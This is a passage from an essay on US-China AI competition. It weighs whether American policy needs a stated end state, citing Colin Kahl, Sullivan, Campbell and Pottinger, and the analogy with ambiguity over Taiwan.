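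Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it as a compliment, but it also illustrates the commitment problem, since an assurance that depends on two leaders may not hold after one of them leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. The two governments set their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

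### Whether the race needs a finish line

Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) that the government is planning for a victory that won't come, because neither the United States nor China can achieve lasting dominance in AI. In his view, the competition has no end point, and each country can lead in some parts of it for years. If he is right, Washington should decide how it wants to live beside a China that also has very capable AI, rather than how to win.

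Kahl's criticism is strongest against documents such as the Action Plan, which promises a win without describing one. It is weaker against people who expect AI research to accelerate itself, because they think one country could pull far ahead even if none has so far. But if they are right, the gap in American policy is more serious, because the government might gain enormous power over other states within a year or two and be as unprepared for it as Truman's was in 1945.

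Some officials have defended doing without an end state. Kurt Campbell and Sullivan wrote in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019) that coexistence with China means treating competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". Sullivan said in a January 2024 speech that decades of attempts to change China had failed, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher answered in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) that America should aim to win. They were unusually clear that winning included a China free of Communist dictatorship. The drawback of stating this goal so clearly in *Foreign Affairs* is that the Communist Party can read it.

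A vague aim has advantages. Nobody in 2021 could have known what AI would be able to do in 2026, so a detailed plan would have needed rewriting every year. An administration that announced generous terms for China would be attacked in Congress, as Acheson was for much less, and one that announced harsh terms might provoke the sabotage it feared. Negotiators also don't like to state their terms early. The United States has left China unsure for decades whether it would defend Taiwan, and there has been no war there.

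American governments have been vague about what they would do over Taiwan but fairly consistent in wanting neither side to change its status by force, so China knows roughly how to avoid a fight. In AI, however, China has no such guide, because the United States hasn't said what China could build, or agree not to build, and then expect to be left alone. If American officials don't say, Chinese officials will have to infer it, and the phrase they have heard most often from the president is that whoever wins, wins.

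Keeping options open also works only for a limited time, because an American breakthrough would take away much of the value of any offer to China. The Pentagon has already written that it doesn't want to strangle or humiliate China. Before a breakthrough, and without publishing a full plan, American negotiators could say at the next round of talks that this applies to AI as well.
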